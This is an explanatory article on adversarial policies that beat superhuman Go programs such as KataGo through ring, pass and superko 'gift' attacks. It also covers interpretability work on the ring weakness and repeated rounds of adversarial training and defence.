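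Other critics argued more convincingly that the attack works only on the bare network. The network is meant to suggest moves for the search to examine, and people rarely play against KataGo with so few visits. One participant reported that David Wu, KataGo's creator, was untroubled for this reason and because the positions were so artificial. The pass attack revealed a real error in what the network had learned, but the error matters little to anyone using KataGo normally.

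Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023), in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, suggest that the weakness lasted for years because it doesn't affect games between people and KataGo. If people had been able to win this way, somebody might have found the weakness and the developers would have fixed it. Wang and colleagues kept the passing rule on and trained a new adversary from scratch. *Pass attack*, a page on their project website, explains that the rule was meant to stop training from settling on the same trick again.

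### The cyclic attack

The new adversary, which captures rings of stones, beat KataGo with or without the passing rule. It still won when KataGo used search.

| KataGo's visits per move | Passing rule | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | On | 1,048 | 100% |
| No search | Off | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | On | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | Off | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | Off | 50 | 82% |
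| 10 million | Off | 50 | 72% |

These results are for the KataGo network before its developers began training it on ring positions in December 2022. A 72 percent win rate over 50 games is consistent with a true rate of about 58 to 84 percent, so the difference between the last two rows may be chance. The drop from 97.3 percent at 4,096 visits to 72 percent at 10 million is too large to be chance.

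Training this adversary took 14 percent as much compute as training KataGo, over a hundred times what the pass attack had needed. Most of that compute went to KataGo's searches in the later stages of the curriculum. The adversary played about a million games, less than 2 percent as many as KataGo had. With 4.7 percent as much compute as KataGo's training, it already won 65 percent of its games at 4,096 visits, and with 7.6 percent it won 94 percent.

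The adversary learned to attack rings without being programmed to look for them. Wang and colleagues had Pelrine, their Go expert, review sample games from throughout its training. He found no consistent plan in the early games. After about 220 million training steps, the adversary was trapping large groups with few liberties left, many of them not rings. This worked against the latest network without search, but almost never when it searched with 4,096 visits. From about 270 million steps the adversary relied mainly on rings, and at around 500 million it began to win regularly against opponents that used search.

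### One game, move by move

*Game analysis*, another page on the project website, follows a game in which KataGo played Black with the passing rule on and searched with 1,600 visits per move.

The adversary played poor moves from the start, and by move 9 KataGo estimated its own winning chances at above 90 percent. A strong human would also have preferred KataGo's position. At move 20 the adversary began building a small square group. By normal standards these stones were dead, because KataGo could surround them and they had no room to make two separate empty points. Elsewhere the adversary stayed close to the edge and let KataGo take the center.

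KataGo's stones surrounded the adversary's small group and connected on the far side, forming a ring. At move 74, the adversary began to use its supposedly dead stones as the inner wall of a trap. Over more than a hundred moves, it slowly surrounded the ring from the outside as well. KataGo often played elsewhere instead of responding. Pelrine suspects that KataGo evaluated this as safe because of its strong position in the center.

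Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with one simple move and won by a wide margin. Pelrine thinks someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found that move. KataGo played elsewhere, and the adversary cut off the ring's escape. The game lasted another 109 moves, and the adversary won by 83.5 points.

KataGo's own win estimates usually give no useful warning of a loss. For most of a lost game, its value head predicts a win with over 99 percent confidence, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. In one game, with KataGo at 4,096 visits, the estimate was 91 percent at move 248, below 1 percent at move 250 and above 99 percent at move 254. It fell and recovered once more before the adversary captured the ring at move 273. A tester who looked for failures by searching for uncertain estimates would have skipped most of this game.

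When the attack fails, the adversary loses by a wide margin because it gives up most of the board to set the trap. *Cyclic attack*, the website's collection of sample games, includes one that it lost by 282.5 points. Pelrine examined ten of its losses and found a ring, or a ring with one stone missing, in every one. In four of them, the adversary could have captured the ring but did not. In the other six, KataGo broke through the encirclement, often with ordinary moves that may have been unrelated to any danger to the ring.

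Large rings that are not already safe for another reason are rare in normal play, but the adversary produces one in nearly every game. *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* estimates that they occur in fewer than 0.1 percent of normal games.

### How much does more search help?

KataGo uses search to examine the consequences of each move, so enough search should reveal that the ring is in danger. Pelrine tested this on ten positions in which KataGo, at 1,600 visits, had played a losing move at its last chance to save the game. With 500,000 visits, it chose a winning move in eight of them.

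The adversary adapted to deeper search by setting its traps earlier. Wang and colleagues compared 25 of its wins against KataGo with weaker search to 25 wins by the final version against KataGo with 10 million visits. The average number of moves between KataGo's last chance to save itself and the capture rose from 6.4 to 8.4. Two extra moves make a large difference to a search because each one multiplies the number of lines it may have to examine.

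They then took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits a move, and gave it a billion visits. It still chose a losing move in all five. A billion visits is about 100 times as much search as programs use in typical computer tournaments, and even 10 million takes more than an hour a move on good home hardware. More search makes KataGo harder to beat, but no practical amount removes the weakness.

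The adversary gained nothing from searching more than 600 visits, but it sometimes loses because it models KataGo as a player that doesn't search. It lost 9 of 50 games against KataGo at a million visits, including 5 in which it had held a winning position. When Wang and colleagues reran these five positions and simulated some of KataGo's search, the adversary found the right move every time. In three of them, 100 simulated visits or fewer were enough. An attacker could therefore achieve higher win rates against this network than those in the table.

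### A strong player's weakness, or just a stronger player?

The adversaries beat KataGo without being better at Go, since most amateurs can beat them. Tony Wang, a novice, beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 points with one color and 65.5 with the other, and the pass adversary by more than 250 points both times.

Wang and colleagues also put the cyclic adversary on a public Go server, where it played more than 2,300 games in a month. Its rank settled at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. The adversary's search still assumed that it was playing KataGo, which put it at a disadvantage against people. But mispredicting their replies would not reduce a strong player to a beginner's level.

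The ring attack is also a general plan that people can learn. Pelrine studied the adversary's games and then played without any computer help. His version has four parts:

1. He builds a small group where KataGo will want to surround it.
2. He surrounds the ring that KataGo forms.
3. He makes sure of the capture before KataGo defends.
4. Throughout the game, he keeps enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the result.

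Pelrine beat KataGo this way at 100,000 visits a move. He lost one game in a 15-game series against a KataGo-based bot, but *Human games* records that he captured the ring in that game too, and the bot had enough points left to win. He reproduced the adversary's results against different settings and with different handicaps, which a person could hardly have done if the adversary had relied on an exact sequence of moves or a peculiar pattern of stones.

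By August 2026, the Chinese Go champion Ke Jie was saying that people can now beat the best programs by "playing dumb," even after giving them nine stones (三言财经, 2026, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*). He said that researchers first used a weak program to beat strong ones, and people then found they could do the same. He also said that knowing the trick would have guaranteed him a win against AlphaGo, which beat him in all three games of their match. Outsiders can't check that claim because DeepMind has not released AlphaGo.

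### Other Go programs

Wang and colleagues next ran the cyclic adversary, without further training, against two other superhuman Go programs. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1 percent) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5 percent). With so few wins, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 12 percent against Leela Zero and about 1 to 8 percent against ELF OpenGo.

These results are poor next to 97 percent but remarkable for a player at beginner level. An earlier version of ELF OpenGo had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. The adversary was also at a disadvantage because its search predicted KataGo's replies, and the other programs repeatedly played different moves.

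A person can adjust to a new opponent more easily than the adversary can. Pelrine won 6 of 9 games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits, and also beat it at 100,000 visits. The adversary's 6.1 percent win rate therefore reflects how closely it had fitted itself to KataGo more than how well Leela Zero handles rings. Other players have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. The project's home page, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that a program built on a different type of neural network is also vulnerable.

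Developers who keep their systems private may still be exposed, because an attacker who can't run a closed program many thousands of times can train against an open one and try the result on the closed one. *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports this kind of transfer in a much simpler setting, where an adversary trained to mislead one simulated robot also harmed robots it hadn't trained against.

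### Is Go unusually vulnerable?

Some researchers in game theory found the result unsurprising. In the online discussion, one commenter quotes a specialist as saying that self-play's failure to produce unexploitable strategies is textbook material. Wang and colleagues replied that most of the machine learning experts they had asked expected the attack to fail. Both can be right, because the theory allows for such weaknesses but doesn't predict how easy they will be to find or how badly the victim will lose. Professionals and other Go players had been using KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before.

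A more serious limitation, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge, is that Go programs may be easier to exploit than other strong systems. Some features of Go suit the cyclic attack. The board is large, the game is long, and one capture can be worth more than 100 points, so an adversary can fall far behind and still win. The adversary didn't form rings or win on boards smaller than 12 by 12, but this may be partly because it had trained much less often on small boards.

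Gleave, McLean and colleagues blame the training method instead. A DeepMind team independently trained a similar adversary against AlphaZero, the self-play program whose method KataGo follows. According to Wang and colleagues, the adversary won 90 percent of games when AlphaZero played without search and 65 percent when AlphaZero had 800 visits. Gleave, McLean and colleagues consider this result and the one against KataGo strong evidence that AlphaZero's approach is inherently vulnerable. But both programs were playing Go, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the training method from the effect of the game.

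Evidence from outside Go suggests that exploitable agents are common. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests agents from three training methods in another two-player game. The researchers froze each agent and trained an exploiter against it until the exploiter stopped improving. On average, the exploiters succeeded 90 to 96 percent of the time, regardless of the agent's training method or which side it played. One of the methods was league training, which uses a varied group of opponents and should leave fewer weaknesses than training an agent against a single copy of itself.

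The attack can fail, at least with 20 million steps of training, as some sumo robots held their own against it. The robots that did lose were also far weaker than human athletes. To find out whether superhuman players of other games have weaknesses as severe as KataGo's, researchers would have to freeze one and train an adversary against it, as Wang and colleagues recommend.

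## Why do learned rules fail in places no tester thought of?

KataGo had played more than 50 million training games when Wang and colleagues attacked it, yet it lost large rings of stones that a near-beginner might have saved. Training corrects a network only in situations that come up in its games, and large rings in danger almost never did. In situations that training doesn't cover, the network's play depends on which rule it happened to learn.

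### Decision boundaries

A decision boundary is the line, in the space of possible situations, where a system switches from one judgment or move to another. For a chess formula that adds up piece values, the boundary between "White is ahead" and "Black is ahead" is where the two totals are equal. KataGo's value head estimates the chance of winning, and its boundary separates positions above 50 percent from those below. The only exact description of that boundary is the network itself, so a tester has to enter positions one at a time to see which side each falls on.

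Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* from a Go program they trained. In one position on an 11-by-11 board, Black is winning, but the program, searching with 512 visits, gives White a 79.9 percent chance of winning on average. Changing one stone breaks a ring, and White's estimated chance drops to 1.7 percent. Black is winning in both positions, but the program's boundary between winning and losing positions wrongly separates them. With 2,048 visits, the program gives White only a 6.5 percent chance in the first position, so more search corrects the error in this case.

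### Why examples don't settle the rule

Suppose a system has to answer yes or no based on 20 features, each either present or absent. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible situations. If training gives the right answer for one million of them, 48,576 are left, and a rule could answer each of those either way. So 2 to the power of 48,576 different rules get every training example right.

Among such rules, training tends to reach the ones the network can express easily, because it adjusts the weights in small steps. These rules often work well in new situations. Almost every Go position after the opening is new to KataGo, and it plays most of them superbly. But when an easy rule differs from the correct one in only a small fraction of the training games, fixing it would barely reduce the network's total error, so it stays in place.

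Ordinary testing draws positions from normal games, so it covers much the same mix of situations as training did and will probably miss the same exceptions.

### How a written rule differs

A programmer can write a correct rule for counting a group's liberties in three steps:

1. Put one stone of the group on a list.
2. For each stone on the list, note the empty points next to it, and add any touching stone of the same color that is not already on the list.
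3. When there are no more stones to add, count the empty points, each of them once.

A reader can see that this works for rings, because step 2 never lists a stone twice. Without that condition, the program would go around a ring forever, and the reader could predict this without running it. The reader can also divide the rule into cases, such as a single stone, a branching group and a ring, and write a test for each.

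KataGo's developers use hand-written code to cover some known weaknesses of Go networks. In a ladder, for example, one player chases a group diagonally across the board with repeated threats to capture it, and a stone on the far side of the board can decide the outcome. Beginners learn ladders early, but Go networks can misjudge them even with thousands of search visits. KataGo's engine therefore works out ladders with ordinary code and gives the network the answer as part of its input. Wang and colleagues point out that this approach can't fix a flaw nobody knows about.

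Large hand-written programs also contain hidden bugs, and people test those programs by sampling too. The short passing rule that Wang's team wrote for KataGo made it throw away stones in a seki, and the published code for the fuzzer MDPFuzz had serious bugs.

People can therefore read a rule and still miss the mistake in it until the program fails. Being able to read the rule helps more after the failure, because a programmer can trace the problem to particular lines, work out which other cases they affect, and change them. When Wang and colleagues found the ring weakness, KataGo's developers learned which positions to worry about, but not which of the network's millions of weights to change.

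### Wu's explanation of the ring weakness

David Wu, KataGo's creator, suspects that the network learned a shortcut for judging whether a group is safe. KataGo uses a convolutional network, in which each layer combines the numbers at a point with those at the points immediately around it. Information mostly spreads one point per layer, so it takes many layers to cross the board, which Wu compares to a game of telephone.

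A network could count a group's liberties by passing totals from stone to stone. If a stone receives a count of 3 from its eastern neighbor and has one liberty of its own to the north, it passes a count of 4 to its western neighbor. Other counts travel east. If the group branches but never rejoins itself, every path ends and the totals are right.

In a ring of stones, the paths never end, so a network can count the same liberties more than once. If a ring of 20 stones has 5 liberties, a count that moves one stone per layer would go around twice in 40 layers and reach 10, making the group look twice as safe as it is. To prevent this, the network would have to track where each liberty came from, which is harder to learn and would use more of its capacity.

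Small rings cause no trouble, because a few layers can take in the whole shape and because small rings appear in almost every game, as the stones around a single empty point. Large rings in real danger are rare, and Wu says a notable case comes up only every few years in top professional play. Wu, posting as lightvector in *Ars Technica article about go*, adds that large ring-shaped groups often survive anyway, in which case the shortcut still gives the right answer.

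The liberty count can't be the whole explanation, because KataGo's engine already counts liberties with ordinary code and marks the stones that have one, two or three. The shortcut would have to matter for groups with more than three liberties, or for eyes, the enclosed empty points that can make a group permanently safe. Wu's forum post mentions both. Wu is more than 70 percent confident that the main cause is the combination of a convolutional network and too few examples, even if some details are wrong.

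### Evidence from edited positions

One reader doubted the explanation because KataGo can solve simpler problems in which a group has liberties on the inside. Wu replied that the ring itself was therefore the likely cause. In a test, Wu took positions that KataGo misjudged and edited them so that the outer group still surrounded the inner one but no longer connected back to itself. KataGo then judged them correctly. It didn't matter whether most of the outer group's liberties lay outside it or between it and the stones inside. Wu also tried three other independently trained programs, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, and all three badly misjudged rings.

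KataGo is nearly certain of winning until just before it loses a ring. In the games that the adversary won, KataGo's average prediction error came close to its normal self-play level only in the last 40 to 50 moves. The adversary's estimates were less confident and changed more slowly. KataGo's overconfidence also fits Wu's explanation, since counting too many liberties could produce it. But any rule that treats rings as safe would make KataGo overconfident, so this evidence doesn't favor Wu's explanation over others.

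Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside the network. They made three pairs of positions. The positions in each pair differed by one or two stones, which completed or broke a ring without changing the best move or the status of any group. They ran the network on each pair without search and compared its activations, the numbers that each layer computes. A layer has 256 channels, each a grid with one number per point on the board. At layer 25 the activations were fairly similar, but at layer 26 two or three channels differed across the entire board.

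The same two channels, M4 and K15, stood out when Wang and colleagues compared the attacked network with a later checkpoint that had trained on ring positions. The difference was weaker when the ring was safe for other reasons. It disappeared when they moved a stone in a position where the ring was already broken, so the channels weren't just reacting to any small change.

These results show that the two channels respond to rings, but not that they cause the mistake. The checkpoint that had trained on rings began to differ clearly from the attacked network at around layers 16 to 22, so the error may begin there. Wang and colleagues accept that layer 26 may not be the root cause. A more direct test would change the values in those channels and check whether KataGo's judgment improves. The activations also don't show whether the network is counting anything, so Wu's explanation remains a plausible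 hypothesis.

### Replacing the convolutional network

Wu did not know whether a transformer, a different type of network, would handle rings better. Tseng and colleagues tested this with a vision transformer, which divides the board into two-by-two patches of points. In every layer, each patch can draw information directly from any other patch. If the ring weakness came from passing information between neighboring points, this network might not have it.

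They kept KataGo's input features and output layers, replaced the convolutional layers between them with 16 transformer layers, and trained the network on its own self-play games. Training took 1,247 GPU-days, meaning days of work by one V100 chip. They estimate it would have taken 563 if they hadn't mistakenly chosen a slow number format.

The program played at about the level of the best human professionals when searching with 32,768 visits a move. At 65,536 visits, it won two of three games against professionals. It lost the other after Ryan Li began with the Flying Dagger, a complicated corner opening. Early versions of KataGo had the same weakness, which its developers fixed by adding positions from that opening to its training data. Tseng and colleagues didn't have those positions. According to *Vision transformer*, the project's page on the experiment, Li agreed to avoid the opening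 in a rematch, and the program won by four points.

The program was also vulnerable to the cyclic attack. Without further training, the adversary that Wang and colleagues had trained against KataGo won 2.5 percent of its games against the new program at 512 visits. After more training against the new program, it won 78 percent at 65,536 visits. Pelrine, the Go expert who had beaten KataGo by hand, also beat this program by capturing a ring. This was the easiest of the study's attacks that he repeated by hand.

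For comparison, Tseng and colleagues trained a small convolutional network in the same way. The retrained adversary beat that network too, so it wasn't relying on a weakness specific to transformers. The transformer became vulnerable early in training and showed no sign of becoming less so as its play improved. At equal playing strength, the transformer may have been slightly more resistant than the convolutional network.

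### What the transformer experiment rules out

The experiment shows that the ring weakness isn't limited to convolutional networks. Convolution could still contribute to the weakness in KataGo, because two kinds of network could make the same mistake for different reasons. The result is also consistent with the part of Wu's explanation about scarce examples, since a transformer trained on games with almost no endangered rings has as little opportunity to learn about them as a convolutional network does.

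The transformer was still highly vulnerable on 13-by-13 boards and misjudged the 11-by-11 position. It should have done much better on these small boards if its weakness came from having too few layers (sixteen) to analyze a whole Go board. Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer, or another design, would fix the weakness.

Some evidence suggests that a network's design affects how vulnerable it is. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained two networks on a million games between strong human players. One was purely convolutional, and the other had three transformer blocks among its ten blocks. Each network played the cyclic adversary 30 times from each of 24 positions that already contained a ring. The attack succeeded 70.4 percent of the time against the convolutional network and 23.9 percent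 against the mixed one.

That is a large improvement, but the adversary had trained only against KataGo, and Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against the mixed network. Tseng's transformer also looked fairly safe and lost 2.5 percent of its games, until the adversary trained against it.

Tseng and colleagues suggest that the cause is either self-play or deep learning more generally. In self-play, both sides have the same blind spot, so neither learns to punish the other's mistake. But Ju's convolutional network learned from human games and still misjudged rings, which suggests that the failure doesn't require self-play. Human players rarely form large rings either. The simplest explanation for both results is that networks tend to misjudge rings when their training games contain too few of them, whoever played the games. Self-play may still make the problem worse by producing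 only games between similar players.

### What could interpretability add to testing?

Interpretability research tries to work out what a network computes by examining its weights and activations. This requires more access than running the network and reading its output, but anyone who downloads KataGo has it. If researchers could recover the rule a network uses, testers could look for cases where the rule should fail instead of waiting to come across them.

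*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) partly recovers such a rule from a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes. Certain channels store the network's plan, and a high number at a point means a box there will move in a particular direction. The network extends these plans forward from the boxes and backward from the goal. When a plan runs into an obstacle, negative values erase its last few steps so that another plan can replace it.

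Interpretability can also show whether a network missed the right answer or found it and then discarded it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied a 15-layer network from the chess program Leela Chess Zero, playing without search. They worked out which move the network would have chosen if it had stopped after each layer, and collected 8,648 puzzle positions in which stopping at an earlier layer would have produced the winning move but the final output was a different one. Most of the winning moves began a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced them with a quiet move.

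Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favored safe play too strongly. When they adjusted the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 percent of these puzzles. On a separate, general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with the same adjustment solved 519 that it had previously failed but failed 129 that it had previously solved, so safe play is often the right choice.

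The positions in those puzzles most likely never came up in training. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that normally produces the network's training targets, which gave the correct move 93.1 percent of the visits on average, so training on these positions would have pushed the network toward the right answer. The network seems instead to have learned a preference for safety that suits ordinary games and applied it where it doesn't work.

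Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found a similar problem in another Leela network. In one position, White can give checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of only 28.8 percent, less than the 35.8 percent it gave a pawn capture. By changing activations and measuring the effects, the researchers linked the error to the network giving too much weight to a defensive concern involving one of White's pawns. Their evidence is detailed but covers one position, and they present this excess weight only as a possible cause of Leela's blind spots in general.

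Both chess teams started from positions where they already knew the right move, so they were explaining failures that ordinary testing could reveal. Testers could use the explanations to choose new cases, such as more sacrifices for Leela. For KataGo, they could search for unusual positions that strongly activate the two channels linked to rings. Progress on the counting rule itself has been slower. In the discussion where Wu explained the hypothesis, Haoxing Du, who had studied Leela Zero's network, said a group looking into a problem related to liberty counting hadn't got very far.

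Testers would still have to check the network's actual moves. Sandmann and colleagues found that Leela's look-ahead, the part of the network that works out future moves, operated normally in the puzzles Leela got wrong. A tester who studied only that part would have expected Leela to solve them.

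## Does training against a known weakness remove it?

Once testers know how a program fails, its developers can add examples of the failure to its training games and train it further. This method, called adversarial training, is the usual repair for a learned player because nobody knows which weights to edit. Gleave and colleagues used it on the simulated runner that fell over when its opponent lay on the ground, and it worked until they trained another opponent that tripped the runner. Developers have repaired KataGo this way several times, and a new attack has followed each repair.

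### KataGo's first repair

David Wu began the repair in December 2022. He started 0.08 percent of self-play games from hand-written positions in which a ring attack was already under way, and left the rest unchanged. KataGo plays both sides of these games. If the side with the ring ignores the danger and loses the ring, training lowers the value head's estimate of that side's chance of winning from similar positions.

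The technique was well established. Tseng and colleagues report that KataGo starts about 14 percent of its self-play games from unusual positions. But the 0.08 percent share was small. Volunteers have uploaded about 340,000 games a week on average since this training run began in 2020, so the share amounts to fewer than 300 games a week. Wu later added ring positions that Go players had found online, which raised it to a few tenths of a percent.

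The original adversary's win rate dropped sharply only after several hundred million training steps. By May 2023, however, KataGo could beat it without any search. *Early adversarial training*, a page on the attack project's website, reports that KataGo won 1,882 of 2,000 games. The network from before the adversarial training had lost every game under the same conditions.

Wang and colleagues then resumed the adversary's training with the May 2023 network as the victim. After 168 million more steps, about a third of its original training, it won 188 of 400 games (47 percent) against KataGo at 4,096 visits. It also won 7 of 40 at 100,000 visits, consistent with a true rate of 7 to 33 percent. The adversary still captured rings, but now it formed them in the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner. KataGo had learned to defend rings like those in its training games, and much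 of that skill did not carry over to rings elsewhere.

### Three definitions of robustness

A repaired program can still lose to a better player, so a loss alone doesn't mean the repair failed. Tseng and colleagues use three definitions of robustness to set a clearer standard.

A program has *human robustness* if opponents can't make it commit game-losing blunders that a person would avoid. Applying this definition requires a hypothetical observer who knows everything about the game and chooses when a person of ordinary skill should take over, because the person can't be expected to know when the program is about to blunder. The program fails if the person, without hindsight, would consistently and deliberately get a much better result. "Consistently" excludes lucky guesses, and "deliberately" excludes habits that help by luck, such as a beginner's habit of capturing stones that are already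 dead, which can happen to stop a ring attack.

*Training-compute robustness* is the amount of computing an attacker needs. For a policy π,

*C*(π, *p*) = the least compute that can train an opponent to win at least a fraction 1 − *p* of its games against π

The opponent isn't allowed to use more computing per move than π does. When *p* is 0.5, *C* can't exceed the computing used to train π, because a second copy of π would win half its games against the first. An attacker who has the weights can make that copy without any training, so *C* is informative only if the attacker can't use them. Testers can only put an upper limit on *C*, because even after one attack succeeds, another that needs less computing may exist.

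*Inference-compute robustness* describes how quickly a program's results improve as it searches more. Tseng and colleagues played each defended program against a copy of itself fixed at 512 visits. Every program needed more search to beat its strongest adversary than to beat this copy, which means that search was worse at correcting the mistakes the adversary exploited than at improving the program's play in general.

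### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues next attacked KataGo's strongest network from December 2023, which had trained on ring positions for a year. To encourage a different kind of attack, they started from a checkpoint of the original adversary saved before it began to rely on rings. The new adversary won 91 percent of its games against KataGo at 512 visits, although they estimate that the network is already superhuman at 64. Training the adversary took 6 percent as much compute as training KataGo.

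The attack uses superko, a rule that forbids any move that would recreate an earlier board position. Without a rule of this kind, two players could capture and recapture the same stones forever. *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary of the study, shows how KataGo loses:

1. The adversary has a group inside KataGo's territory that is dead unless it gets one more eye.
2. KataGo places a stone next to another of its own, where the adversary can capture both. This is the gift.
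3. The adversary captures the two stones by playing one.
4. KataGo would normally recapture that one stone, but doing so would restore the board to how it was before the gift, so superko forbids it.
5. The adversary completes the eye on its next turn, and its dead group comes back to life.

*Positional adversarial training*, another page on the project's website, follows one such game. By move 24, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98 percent. It first offered two stones at move 206, when the adversary couldn't yet benefit. At move 263, the adversary made one eye for a group at the top of the board, so another gift there would save it. KataGo made that gift at move 344 and a similar one on the left side at move 366, and lost by 10.5 points.

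This is an odd mistake because KataGo trained under superko and its input marks the moves that the rule forbids. The gift would not help KataGo even without the rule.

The weakness probably predated the ring repair, and a year of training on rings had not removed it. After Tseng's team reported the attack, Wu checked older networks and found that they also misjudged these positions.

More search stops the gift attack. The adversary's win rate falls steeply once KataGo has more than 1,024 visits, because the punishment always comes a few moves after the gift. In a ring attack, the adversary can set the trap many moves before the capture. Pelrine, the Go expert, reproduced the gift attack against KataGo at one visit but failed at 256 and 512 visits.

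### More ring attacks

Tseng and colleagues also resumed training the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network. Over several months, they kept updating its opponent to KataGo's newest checkpoint, so they called it the continuous adversary. It won 65 percent of its games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits and 27 percent at 65,536. It built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, perhaps because KataGo's training had left fewer ways to attack. Pelrine failed more than 20 times before winning this way at 512 visits. In that game, the last threat to the ring also threatened to capture other valuable stones, which may have disguised its purpose.

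In February 2024, Wu added positions from both adversaries to KataGo's training. This stopped both attacks almost completely, so Tseng and colleagues trained a new adversary against the May 2024 network. It built larger, longer rings and won 56 percent of its games even at 65,536 visits.

| KataGo network | Adversary | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Original | No search | 6% |
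| May 2023 | Original, trained further | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023 | Continuous | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Continuous | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | Gift | 512 | 0% |
| May 2024 | Continuous | 4,096 | 3% |
| May 2024 | Large ring | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | Large ring | 65,536 | 56% |

The large-ring adversary took 293 GPU-days to train, not counting the training it had inherited. This was 0.7 percent of the compute used to train the May 2024 network, or 9 percent with the inherited training included. The adversary's win rate was still rising when Tseng and colleagues stopped training it.

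The rise from 27 to 56 percent at 65,536 visits doesn't mean that KataGo got worse between December and May. The large-ring adversary also won 35 percent of its games against the December network at that setting, without having trained against it, so the continuous adversary had missed a better attack on that network. Pelrine also found large rings easier to use, beating the December network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt.

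### Nine rounds of attack and defense

KataGo's developers had repaired it a few times, using a small share of its training games. Tseng and colleagues tested a more intensive defense. They started with the 2022 KataGo network and the original adversary, then alternated between two steps:

1. They trained the defender against a frozen copy of the latest adversary until its win rate leveled off.
2. They froze the defender and trained the adversary to beat it.

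In step 1, the defender played 18 percent of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself, to stay good at ordinary Go. A self-play game provides training moves from both sides, while a game against the adversary provides only the defender's. About 90 percent of the training data therefore came from self-play. In trial runs, the defender's general play often weakened when self-play supplied 80 percent or less of the data, and its progress against the adversary slowed when self-play supplied 95 percent or more.

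Each defender soon won over 95 percent of its games against its latest opponent at 256 visits. The ninth defender lost only a few percent of its games against all the earlier adversaries. A developer who tested it only against those adversaries would have concluded that the training had removed the weakness.

Tseng and colleagues then trained a ninth adversary against the ninth defender. The adversary won 59 percent of its games at 4,096 visits and 42 percent at 65,536.

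A real attacker would not have access to all the intermediate defenders, so the researchers also trained a new adversary that had never played them. It won 81 percent of its games against the ninth defender at 512 visits. Training it took 1,401 GPU-days, which is just under 5 percent of the 28,296 used to train the defender and the adversaries it trained against, or about 6 percent of the defender's own training.

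The fresh adversary attacks rings that contain bamboo joints. A bamboo joint is a normally reliable connection between two pairs of stones with a one-space gap between them. If the opponent plays on one of the two empty points, the owner plays on the other and the pairs are connected. The adversary surrounds the ring and threatens to split a joint. The defender connects it, which uses up one of the ring's last liberties, and the adversary captures the whole ring. The defender could have avoided this by capturing one of the many stones the adversary had left exposed.

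All nine trained adversaries also captured rings, though the rings varied in size, location, and the stones inside them. In most of these attacks, the defender can save its ring by capturing the small group inside before the adversary closes in. A person who knows how to stop one version can almost certainly stop the others. The defenders trained on many versions but didn't learn a general solution.

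### What the defenses achieved

None of these programs is human-robust, since an amateur could make the correct defensive move almost every time. But the defenses made some attacks much less effective. The fresh adversary's win rate fell from 81 percent at 512 visits to 4 percent at 4,096, and further training had stopped improving it. The win rate of another new adversary, which begins its games by passing several times, fell from 91 to 5 percent. Extra search had helped the undefended network far less against the original adversary.

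The ninth adversary's 42 percent win rate at 65,536 visits shows that the ninth defender still had weaknesses that search didn't fix. The ninth adversary and the fresh adversary had both trained only against defenders using up to 512 visits, so the difference in their results came from the strategies they happened to learn. Tseng and colleagues couldn't predict whether more training would have helped the fresh adversary. The original adversary had also made little progress for hundreds of GPU-days before it suddenly improved.

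*Beyond the Board* concludes that the defenses increased the compute needed for new attacks. The ninth adversary took 7,337 GPU-days in total, over three times as many as the original, and won less often. The increase mainly applies when the defender searches deeply. At 256 visits, the fresh adversary was winning more than 60 percent of its games after about 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original adversary reached that rate against the undefended network. Attackers can also use less compute by starting from an existing adversary, as the large-ring attack did.

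The nine rounds made the defender somewhat weaker overall. It lost 66 percent of its games to the 2022 network when both used 4,096 visits, although it was still clearly superhuman. Wu's repair used far fewer adversarial games, and KataGo kept getting stronger.

### Why attack cost 18 times as much as defense

Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days and training the defenders took 282. In the fourth round, the adversary took 1,195 and the defender 8.

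The adversaries needed 14 times as many training steps in total as the defenders. A defender already plays excellent Go and only has to change how it handles certain positions, which come up in its games against the adversary. The first defender's win rate leveled off after just 14 GPU-days. The adversary has to find a new plan by trial and error, against an opponent that has just learned to beat its old one. It wins few games at first, so it has little success to learn from.

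Each of those steps also took about 30 percent more compute. An adversary's training games require more compute as its victim searches more, and the fresh adversary needed slightly over four times as much compute to progress from 256 to 1,024 visits. Tseng and colleagues think they could have skipped 420 GPU-days of training against an unfinished defender in the fourth round. Without that training, attack would still have taken nearly 17 times as much compute as defense.

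This ratio favors developers once somebody has shown them an attack. Each repair took about 31 GPU-days on average. But developers who want to fix attacks before anyone uses them have to find the attacks first, and a round of finding and repairing took about 600 GPU-days on average.

The number of rounds developers would need depends on how well the program generalizes. Suppose ring attacks came in five sizes, five locations and five inner shapes, and the program had to train on every combination separately. The developers would need 125 rounds and 75,000 GPU-days, more than three times the GPU time KataGo's training had used by 2022. If training on one size also protected against the other four, 25 rounds would be enough. In either case, an attacker would need only one combination that the developers had missed.

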